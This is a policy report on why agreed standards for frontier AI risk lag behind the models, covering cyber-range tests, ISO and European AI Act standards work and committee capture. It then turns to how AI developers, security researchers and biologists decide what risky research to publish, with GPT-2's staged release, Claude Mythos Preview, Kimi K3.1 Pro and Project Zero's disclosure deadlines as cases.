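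The institute had only just begun to use Zero Energy, so the main evidence that it was hard is that GPT-5.6 Sol failed it repeatedly. Its builders were still surprised. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The time and cost of a typical successful run also fell quickly, from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

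The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A customer using the public version would have a much harder time. Even with these caveats, the test would not give a committee a lasting measure. If a committee had adopted Zero Energy in the autumn, a pass would still have shown that a model was dangerous, but the committee could no longer have used the test to tell a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one.

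Standards take too long to make to keep pace with frontier AI. Less than 33 weeks passed between April, when a model first finished the weakly defended network, and mid-November, when the institute completed its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardened one. An ISO standard needs 38 weeks for its votes and comment rounds alone.

### Who does the drafting

The best evidence on how these committees work comes from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), which draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards and uses fairness in large language models as its case. The study relied on interviews because very little about standards-making is public. For many bodies there is no record of who proposed or helped draft a standard, and there are no public datasets on who has adopted one. The interviewees included people who use standards and people in rival organisations,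 as well as committee members, who have a stake in the standards they write. One interviewee said that to some of those members "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

The interviewees credited the international bodies with a good reputation among governments and industry, well-tested procedures, members from many countries and a record of standards that made a difference. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. One interviewee called AI standards work the most diverse standards process they had ever been involved in.

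Members don't all have equal influence, however. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Small companies and poorer countries have the same difficulty, and delegates from poorer countries often abstain because they haven't been able to follow the discussion. Some interviewees also said that multinational companies place their experts on several national committees at once. Each country has one vote, so a company that does this well can influence several.

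A more representative committee also finds it harder to work quickly. Some people could attend only now and then, and those who replaced them reopened questions that the committee had nearly settled.

In 2025, Roberts and Ziosi reported that interviewees described several of the companies building the most capable models, including OpenAI, as largely absent from formal standards work, partly because they had no tradition of it. OpenAI has since proposed international standards, and the Frontier Model Forum supports the new American project, so this may be changing. Standards committees need frontier developers because they know how the models work, but have to worry about their influence once they join.

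### How much risk is too much

Even with perfect measurements, a committee would still have to decide where to set the limit. Suppose testers agreed that a model makes a novice twice as likely to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. The committee would have to judge whether that increase is too much, given the model's benefits to everyone else.

Standards bodies are uncomfortable with questions about fairness. Their procedures require members to argue on technical grounds, and several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that this could work for fairness. Countries don't agree on what fairness requires. American practice includes a four-fifths rule, under which a hiring process looks suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that a system built to that rule would be illegal in the UK. An ISO and IEC report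 avoids the disagreement by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not addressing fairness directly. Such a text is easier for a committee to agree on but less useful to someone who needs to know whether a system is fair.

Roberts and Ziosi did not choose fairness as a representative case, and it is only partly comparable to frontier risks. No committee member favours biological weapons, but developers and governments disagree about how small a chance of disaster is tolerable and how much useful science a model should refuse to help with in order to reduce that chance.

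Choosing a test pressure for boilers is also partly a decision about how much safety to require. A boiler might be tested at one and a half times its working pressure, while a ship's boiler could be tested at twice. Engineers could make this decision without much controversy because they had a century of explosions to learn from and the danger was mostly to people nearby. A frontier model could cause an unprecedented disaster among people who never used it, so a committee of engineers has less claim to decide for them.

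### Incentives and secrecy

Companies work hard on compatibility standards unprompted, because a phone maker whose charger fits no one else's cable will lose customers, and a railway with a different track gauge can't take its neighbour's trains. Roberts and Ziosi contrast these with standards meant to protect third parties from harm, which companies usually adopt only under pressure from a regulator or customer, or for fear of scandal. Most AI standards are protective, since one company's model doesn't need to be compatible with another's to work.

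Big retailers can require certificates from their suppliers, but no single customer has that much leverage over the developers of general-purpose models, who sell to every industry. Models are also awkward to certify because developers change them constantly, so a certificate might lose its meaning soon after an auditor signs it. Some interviewees thought it made more sense to certify the organisation. That partly explains why the best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management-system standard.

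Industry groups and government institutes also publish many guidance documents, benchmarks and technical reports that work much like standards, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. A developer can pick whichever document suits it best, and has little reason to help write a stricter one.

Secrecy makes standards harder to agree on. METR's evaluators had unusually good access to the company for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Its stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

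A developer may withhold evidence in good faith. Evidence about how much a model speeds up AI research helps people judge the danger, but a rival could also use it to catch up. If catching up makes the race more dangerous, keeping the evidence private may even be the responsible choice. But a standards committee can't build on results its members aren't allowed to see. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so it would help to have more people read it.

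Cotra argues that competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly through publication, because sharing details privately is difficult both socially and legally. People have tried private exchanges between companies and found them very hard to run. Researchers at AI companies read their rivals' published reports for practical ideas, but the reports seldom give enough detail for anyone to copy a method and test whether it works elsewhere. Without such tests, no one can tell whether a safety method works in general or only for one company's models, and a standards committee needs to know this before it can require every company to use the method.

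### Rivalry between states

Agreement on frontier AI standards would eventually have to include the United States and China, because a standard that covers only one country's developers does not bind developers elsewhere. Each power seems to be building its own system, though there is less direct evidence about this obstacle than about the others. American companies want allies to align with NIST's framework, and China's detailed standards come from a domestic committee that works under government direction.

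A World Trade Organization agreement encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, but lets them depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aims. The EU has used this freedom. Roberts and Ziosi report that European standards bodies adopted some of the ISO and IEC texts on AI, but that in other areas the international texts were judged inadequate for the AI Act. Although the EU and the United States are allies, their approaches already differ considerably.

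*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that EU officials were still interested in a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. Even with a political deal, someone would still have to write the technical content.

### The European standards for the AI Act

The EU is the best test of whether political will can overcome these obstacles. Its standards bodies had a formal request and a deadline, and the AI Act gives companies a reason to follow harmonised standards, because those that do are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover. The bodies also had an easier subject than frontier AI, since the standards concern what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure. The Act deals with general-purpose models separately, so these standards cover a frontier model only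 as a component of a high-risk system.

The European Commission made its request in May 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated. The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC had set up in 2021. The Act was published in July 2024, and the Commission later amended the request. Drafters therefore spent the first year writing standards for a law whose wording could still change.

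The committee was supposed to finish by August 2025, a year before most of the duties on high-risk systems would begin, so that companies could prepare. But the work slipped into 2026. If nothing had changed, companies would have had to obey the law without the standards meant to explain how.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. CEN and CENELEC set out the measures in a public notice, which gives the last quarter of 2026 as the new target:

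- A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally do the drafting, would then see them for information and final comments.
- If the public vote on a draft, called the Enquiry, came out in favour, the committee could skip the Formal Vote that usually follows. It would deal with comments from the Enquiry in the next version of the standard, after publishing the current one.

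Members objected that this undermined consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that the Enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders, and that the committee had attracted the widest participation in the history of European AI standards.

The objectors had a point. ISO also lets a draft skip its final vote, but only if the draft needs no technical changes. Under the October measures, a national body could raise a sound technical objection, lose the vote, see the standard published with the flaw and have to wait until the next edition for a possible fix. National bodies kept their main safeguard, the power to reject a draft at the Enquiry, but they lost most of the bargaining that normally follows a favourable vote.

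A month later, in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until standards and other compliance aids were ready, with fixed dates as a backstop. The legislators settled on fixed dates alone, and the Council gave its approval at the end of June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The main group of high-risk systems now has until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before, and the duties are unchanged (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, last updated October 2026).

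CEN and CENELEC gave up part of their procedure to save a few months, and the legislators then postponed the deadline by well over a year. If the committee had known the later date from the start, it might have kept its Formal Vote.

At least one standard is now finished. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. This came almost three and a half years after the request. EN 18286 covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI, so it is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001. The rest of the set is due by the end of December under the October 2025 plan. In late November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make sure that the bodies writing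 the standards work more openly.

Europe's experience suggests that a mandate and a deadline aren't enough. The delays came even though the uses of the technology are known in advance, which won't be true for anyone writing standards for frontier models.

### A failure, or a sensible delay?

Many people regard the missing standards as a plain failure, because frontier developers have had years and enormous budgets, have described the dangers themselves, and still don't share a test for any of those dangers. Others reply that early standards would lock in bad practice, because a committee can only write down what people know at the time, and a standard is hard to change once laws and contracts refer to it.

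The second view has good evidence behind it. A law on ships' boilers can still work when it lags years behind the engineers' code, but AI changes much faster. A committee that standardised hacking tests in April 2026 might well have chosen a weakly defended network as its benchmark. One that standardised misalignment assessments in August would probably have drawn heavily on methods like Anthropic's, which METR then found could not confidently rule out misalignment. In both cases, a company could have been certified for passing a test that experts no longer trusted.

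But practices can also become fixed while standards are delayed. Companies' own frameworks fill the gap, and California and New York now give them legal force. Those frameworks can become as hard to change as a standard, without an open committee ever having examined them. How quickly a standard becomes outdated also depends on what it contains. A numerical limit on hacking ability may be obsolete within months, but a requirement to publish test conditions, the number of runs and which safeguards were switched off would stay useful much longer. It would also make the next limits easier to write.

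Roberts and Ziosi propose a division of labour. They argue that ISO and similar bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, and write general standards for processes and management rather than try to standardise the frontier. Faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI institutes, would write the detailed technical specifications underneath. A shipping container doesn't need this second layer, because a standard that gives its dimensions and strength is enough to build and test one. For AI, a standard might require a developer to evaluate its model, and a specification from another body would describe the test. That body could replace the test when it no longer suited newer models.

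Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. One was for new bodies to take over completely, as happened with the internet, when ISO's standards lost out to those of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a more informal group of engineers. They rejected this because companies have less incentive to write strong protective standards by themselves, and established bodies already have links to governments and certifiers. The other was for the established bodies to use their fast-track procedures more. This would weaken the consensus process, which is the main thing these bodies have to offer, and would still be too slow.

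The proposal takes a sensible approach to speed, but it doesn't solve the problem of getting broad agreement on something testable. The general standard would have broad agreement but contain little that anyone could test, while a smaller group, closer to the developers, would write the testable specification. The links between the two layers are also incomplete. Two consortia, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, have formal liaisons with the ISO and IEC committees on AI, but Roberts and Ziosi found that relations with government AI institutes appeared weak. Even a fast process may not keep up, as AISI discovered with Zero Energy.

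Each reading explains part of the gap. The lack of agreed limits on model capabilities mostly reflects immature science, and a committee that rushed to set limits might do harm. The lack of common rules for reporting evidence is harder to excuse, because companies know how they ran their tests and could describe them in a common format now, before anyone settles what level of risk is acceptable. Cotra also wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone argues over compliance.

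### Private consensus and the fear of capture

Someone has to decide who runs any committee that writes these standards. Mueller argues for consensus standards from private bodies. Developers know things about their models that officials don't, and they are more likely to follow rules they helped write. A private committee can also include companies from several countries without waiting for a treaty, and can revise its standards without going back to a legislature. The secret American benchmark for covered models is an example of a standard made without such a committee.

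Critics fear capture, meaning that the companies a standard is supposed to restrain will end up controlling what it requires. Much in the Oxford interviews supports this fear. Rules on balance can limit how many seats an industry holds, but they do little when some members can spend 80 hours a week on the work and others only five. Fast-track procedures increase the risk because fewer people scrutinise the text. In the INCITS project on frontier AI, the Frontier Model Forum's backing brings expertise that the committee needs, but the Forum is an association of the companies that the standard would cover.

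The internet is an encouraging precedent for private standards, but it applies less well to frontier AI than it seems to. If an engineer proposed a bad protocol for exchanging data, other people's machines wouldn't connect, so the engineer would soon find out, and their employer would suffer along with everyone else. A lax limit on a model's hacking ability produces no such warning. The developer gains by releasing its model sooner, and the harm falls on a hospital or power company that had no part in setting the limit.

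Capture therefore matters more when a committee sets limits on acceptable risk than when it writes test methods. For test methods, private consensus looks like the better choice. The companies have most of the expertise, rivals have a reason to expose a test that favours one of them, and outside scientists can repeat a published method and report that it doesn't work. But all the developers may gain from a generous risk limit, and outsiders can't refute a limit by experiment. Private committees could reasonably write the tests while a public authority, answerable to the people who would bear the risk, sets the limits.

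## How have AI researchers and companies decided what to publish?

With no public authority setting limits on risk, AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to publish. Until about 2019, few of them thought there was much to decide. Machine-learning researchers posted their papers publicly online, often with the code, and the few who held results back mostly feared that a rival would publish first.

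Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether this should change. The 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, campaign groups and OpenAI, and their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. They described how criminals and governments might use AI for hacking, drone attacks and propaganda, then asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing a result or not publish it at all. They suggested four things to explore:

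- Risk assessment before publication. In areas of special concern, such as research on hacking, somebody would assess a result and decide how openly to share it.
- Central access. Customers would use a capability through a provider's service without seeing the technical details.
- Selective sharing. Organisations that met set criteria for security and ethics would exchange results among themselves.
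- Lessons from other fields whose research can do both good and harm.

Brundage and colleagues put these forward as research questions, and asked whether risk assessment might be premature while few critical systems relied on AI. They doubted that restricting code would stop well-funded attackers, who could steal it, but thought a mix of measures, including careful disclosure, could reduce the risk from less capable ones. They warned that companies might cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real motive was competition. They argued that anyone who restricted publication should give their reasons in public so that others could judge those reasons.

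A year later OpenAI tried something similar. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had helped write the report, also signed OpenAI's announcement.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects, and it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

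*Better language models and their implications*, which OpenAI published on 14 February 2019, said that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, but published a technical paper, code for generating text and a model less than a tenth of the size. It called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but expected few to do so at first, giving the field time to discuss the implications.

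At that point OpenAI had set no timetable for releasing the rest and had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model. Synced (2019), an AI news site, dates the final release to 5 November, almost nine months after the first.

| Date in 2019 | Largest model released | What else OpenAI released or shared |
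|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of output from all four sizes and part of the training data; the two larger models went to selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

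Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size of model, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and how soon others would build something similar. It concluded that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, so there was less to gain by withholding it.

Outsiders soon replicated the full model too, and by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. One replicator was ConnorJL, an undergraduate in Munich, who reports in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project, with free computing from a Google research programme. The student planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone offered a convincing reason not to, but later changed their mind, according to OpenAI's technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts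 of Language Models* (2019).

Two master's students at Brown University did publish their replication of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no previous experience with language models and that the computing, which Google again provided, was worth about $50,000. The students' model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most datasets. They released it in late August, which made a close equivalent of the full-size GPT-2 available to anyone more than two months before OpenAI published the original.

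Other groups followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that builds tools for language models, decided in May not to release the large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also held back the largest versions of Grover, a similar model, at first. OpenAI took this as evidence that coordination was difficult but possible. By August, however, Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters.

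### What OpenAI learned from the delay

OpenAI used the time to have outsiders study the full model. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2 and selected by a human. In one group, 72 per cent found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. The company didn't think this was enough to rely on alone, because it had estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

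In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. The finding doesn't show that the staged release prevented harm, because OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse even after OpenGPT-2 became available in August.

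The experiment also had no criterion for stopping. OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use might change its plans, but it didn't specify what kind of finding or how much malicious use. In August, it said that results like those from Cornell's research made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November, it cited a later Cornell survey as a reason to release the full model, which scored only slightly higher for credibility than the 774-million-parameter version (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72). Each inference is reasonable, but a threshold chosen in advance would have made the decision easier to check.

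### The critics

Some researchers called the February announcement a publicity stunt. Others thought OpenAI had a valid concern but had chosen the wrong remedy. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as lab-made viruses, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Zhang argued that society can protect itself from the first kind only by restricting access, but that the second loses much of its power once people know what it can do. In Zhang's view, Photoshop caused no catastrophe because everybody has heard of it. Zhang accepted a short delay before the release of a particularly dangerous model if the developer committed to a date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* disputed the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never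 been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

After the August release, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported further reactions. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued that withholding the model delayed work on countermeasures more than it delayed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen of Nvidia thought that a staged release achieved little for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley called it "a useful experiment", though he was research director of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member.

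Delay also held back people with good uses for the model. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* gives the example of a doctor at Imperial College London who, once GPT-2 was available, took only 24 hours to adapt it to write scientific abstracts. According to the same report, independent researchers find it harder to evaluate a model when they have only part of it.

### GPT-2 in hindsight

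The most informative critic is Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and had moved to Anthropic by 2024. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better models that came out much later, and so far with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. Clark thought the most disruptive use had probably been one OpenAI hadn't listed, mass-producing low-grade content to make money.

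Clark thinks OpenAI went wrong partly by imagining what an evil version of itself would do with the model. Very few organisations have that much skill and money, and misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT made language models easy for anyone to use. OpenAI had also tested only some of its fears. It studied fake news articles, for instance, but ran no experiment on impersonation.

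Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies of it, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. No one can test this, but the title of the Brown students' post, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", is consistent with it.

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, that training it originally cost about $43,000 and took a week. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a better-scoring model in about three hours for $73. When the cost of reproducing a model falls that fast, withholding it can only delay others from getting the same capability. The value of that delay depends on what people do with it, and OpenAI's partners did produce useful research on persuasion and detection.

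Staged release works only if nobody leaks the later stages. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Attempts at shared norms

GPT-2 led some researchers to conclude that laboratories needed common rules instead of each improvising its own. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, worked on the problem with OpenAI and others from 2019. This work led to its 2021 white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which made six recommendations.

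For individual researchers:

1. Disclose additional information in papers.
2. Make it normal to discuss what the research might lead to.

For the people who lead research organisations:

3. Review possible consequences earlier in a project.
4. Commend researchers who identify harmful consequences.

For conferences and journals:

5. Make engagement with possible consequences one of the criteria in peer review.
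6. Set up a separate review process for papers based on their risks and consequences.

None of these specifies which results to withhold. Partnership on AI's online guidance gives more practical detail, including several ways to time a release. Researchers can wait until safeguards are ready, announce a fixed date, or hold a result until another group is about to publish something similar. To keep the credit for a delayed discovery, they can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the paper, which later proves they had already written it.

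In its guidance, the Partnership also acknowledged why voluntary restraint is difficult. If one organisation delays a release to work on safeguards, a competitor can launch its own system without any. A conference that requires open data may reject a paper from a team that withheld its data for good reasons. The AI field also can't simply copy coordinated disclosure from computer security, because a software maker can usually fix a flaw in its product, but nobody can fix people's tendency to believe a realistic fake video. Like Brundage and colleagues, the Partnership worried that a company might use responsible publication as a cover for protecting its intellectual property.

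The white paper was not binding, and the Partnership offered it as a basis for further discussion. Little public evidence indicates that it changed what companies publish. The frontier safety frameworks that companies began writing in 2023 require a review of dangerous capabilities, much as the third recommendation suggests, but they cover model releases and contain little about research papers.

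Conferences can do more because researchers want their papers accepted. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every submitted paper to include a statement of the good and bad effects the work might have on society. Ethics advisers examined some of the papers, and the conference rejected four of the more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

NeurIPS required the separate statement for one year. In 2021 it replaced the statement with a weaker requirement, a checklist whose many questions included whether the authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors could answer no if they explained why. Even the original statement came late in the process, since researchers submit a paper after they have finished the work, and often after they have posted it online.

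### What researchers wanted

The best evidence of what researchers thought about publication is a survey conducted while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2 model, reported by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey.

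One question in the survey asked whether companies, universities and governments that do machine-learning research should practise "pre-publication review", which it defined as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents agreed, 20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat. Support was higher among those who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it higher priority.

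In a second set of questions, respondents rated how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Each respondent rated three parts, chosen at random from seven, on a six-point scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". Eighty-four per cent chose the top rating for a high-level description of the methods, but only 22 per cent chose it for the trained model. Respondents also thought researchers should nearly always share their results and a detailed account of their methods, but on average they wanted to encourage researchers to share code and training data, not require it. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers.

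In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper but kept the model, which fits these preferences fairly well. But the survey doesn't show that most researchers approved of withholding models for safety. Someone might choose a lower rating because they think a company has the right to keep what it paid for, or because large models are inconvenient to share. It is also easier to agree to a serious discussion than to accept that a reviewer may block your paper, and the definition of review didn't mention that power.

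The sample also has limits. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics, and their work was cited less. They all answered before ChatGPT was released and before language models were worth billions of dollars.

### When secrecy became good business

In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2, citing safety, when it had no product to protect. The following year it sold access to the next model, GPT-3, without publishing the weights. This was close to the central-access arrangement that Brundage and colleagues had suggested as a safety measure, but it was also an obvious way to make money.

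By 2023 companies were withholding methods as well as models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives no details of the model's size, design, training data or training method, and cites both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though safety would matter more later.

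Google DeepMind appears to have restricted publication largely for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting of papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Former staff said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that rivals could use, or results that made its Gemini models look bad. A person close to the company said that the changes saved researchers from working on papers that would never be approved, and that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year.

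DeepMind's managers decided what counted as strategic, and no standards body or outside safety panel set these rules. The managers had every right to decide, since a company doesn't owe its competitors its research. But commercial vetting can suppress information that would help with safety. One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. The person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security flaws, and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem.

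### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, which Amodei and Clark had helped to found, decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it first gave access to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI did in 2019, and AISI's cyber-range tests supported it. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear on how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws in practice.

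On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The model's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). So the delay gave defenders a head start and gave Anthropic time to prepare a version it considered safe enough to sell.

Restricting the model probably cost Anthropic sales, which makes its safety reasons more believable. But the restriction also had commercial benefits, since a model too dangerous to release attracts attention and large customers may value early access. Competition may also have influenced when the restriction ended, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

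Anthropic made both decisions and chose who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose early users, partly because outside auditors might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results. No such board existed in 2026. The US government overrode Anthropic's judgement with export controls three days after Fable 5 launched.

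### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish its model's weights, so it couldn't rely on filters or on passing risky requests to a weaker model. Instead, it tried to make the model itself less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data.

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that Moonshot lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It released the model on 23 October and the weights on 4 November.

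Removing knowledge from the training data should be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because an attacker has to put the knowledge back. But an attacker may not need to do that if the model still scores 81 per cent. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product.

Moonshot said the filtering was meant to limit misuse, and there is no obvious commercial reason to make a model worse at something. There is a commercial reason to publish the weights, because open weights attract developers who might otherwise use an American company's service. The filtering evidently left the model competitive. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an independent index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

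Moonshot decided for itself that 81 per cent was low enough to publish. Unlike Anthropic with Fable 5, it could not reverse that decision. Anthropic and OpenAI also could not have reversed a decision to publish the attacks on cryptography that they chose to withhold in December 2026.

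## How do computer security and biology decide what to publish?

Computer-security researchers and biologists were deciding whether to publish risky research long before AI developers were. According to Partnership on AI, both fields have procedures for publishing such work, while AI has advanced so fast that its researchers have had less time to develop any. Security researchers usually give a software maker a few months to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Biologists have no comparable routine for dangerous papers, and the US government has focused mostly on deciding which experiments to fund.

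### Why security researchers settled on deadlines

In the 19th century, locksmiths argued about whether to publish the flaws in locks or keep them secret, and software researchers later divided in much the same way. Supporters of full disclosure published everything about a flaw as early as possible. They argued that customers can't demand a repair for a flaw they don't know about, and that the maker may not fix it without that demand. Criminals may also have found the flaw already, in which case secrecy hides it only from their victims. The security expert Bruce Schneier took this side in a 2007 essay, arguing that only public scrutiny reliably improves security.

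Software makers mostly wanted researchers to keep quiet about a flaw until a patch was ready. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called for an end to "information anarchy". Most users can do nothing about a flaw until the maker supplies a patch, but published details let people with little skill carry out attacks they could not have devised themselves.

Immediate publication exposes users who have no defence, but waiting for the maker's permission can leave them exposed for years. A deadline gives each side most of what it wanted. The maker gets time to work in private, and the researcher publishes on a known date whether or not the maker has acted, so the maker cannot delay publication by stalling. The two sides can still disagree about the number of days, but they can compromise on that much more easily than on whether to publish at all.

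Only people who want a flaw repaired follow the deadlines. Criminals and companies that sell attack tools have no reason to report the flaws they find. Some honest researchers have also resented the arrangement. In 2009, three of them announced a "No More Free Bugs" campaign, complaining that companies profited from reports without paying for them.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher first reports the flaw privately to the product's maker, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. If the faulty code appears in many companies' products, or the maker doesn't reply, the researcher can go through a coordinating body that passes the report on and tracks repairs.

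The maker then confirms the flaw, works out which products it affects, and writes and tests a patch. It releases the patch with a public notice telling users what to install. The researcher publishes the technical details after that, or at the deadline if there is still no patch.

Two international standards cover the maker's part. ISO/IEC 29147 has requirements and recommendations for receiving reports and informing users. ISO (2018) describes coordination as especially important when a flaw affects several makers. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work between receiving a report and informing users, such as testing the flaw and preparing a repair, according to a catalogue entry for CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 29147:2020* (2020), the European edition of ISO/IEC 29147.

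The committee largely wrote down what careful companies already did. PlaxidityX's *ISO/IEC 29147:2018* dates the standard's first edition to February 2014, about 12 years after Culp's essay. The standard is voluntary and applies to "vendors who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure". Coordinated disclosure spread without a binding technical standard because researchers could enforce it themselves by publishing.

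### Project Zero's 90 days

The best-known disclosure deadline is that of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. A software maker has 90 days to produce a patch. If it meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. The Record (2021) notes that installation can take days or weeks in complex corporate networks.

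Suppose Project Zero reports a flaw on 1 March, which makes the deadline 30 May. If the maker releases a patch on 10 April, the team publishes the details on 10 May. If there is still no patch on 30 May, the team publishes them anyway.

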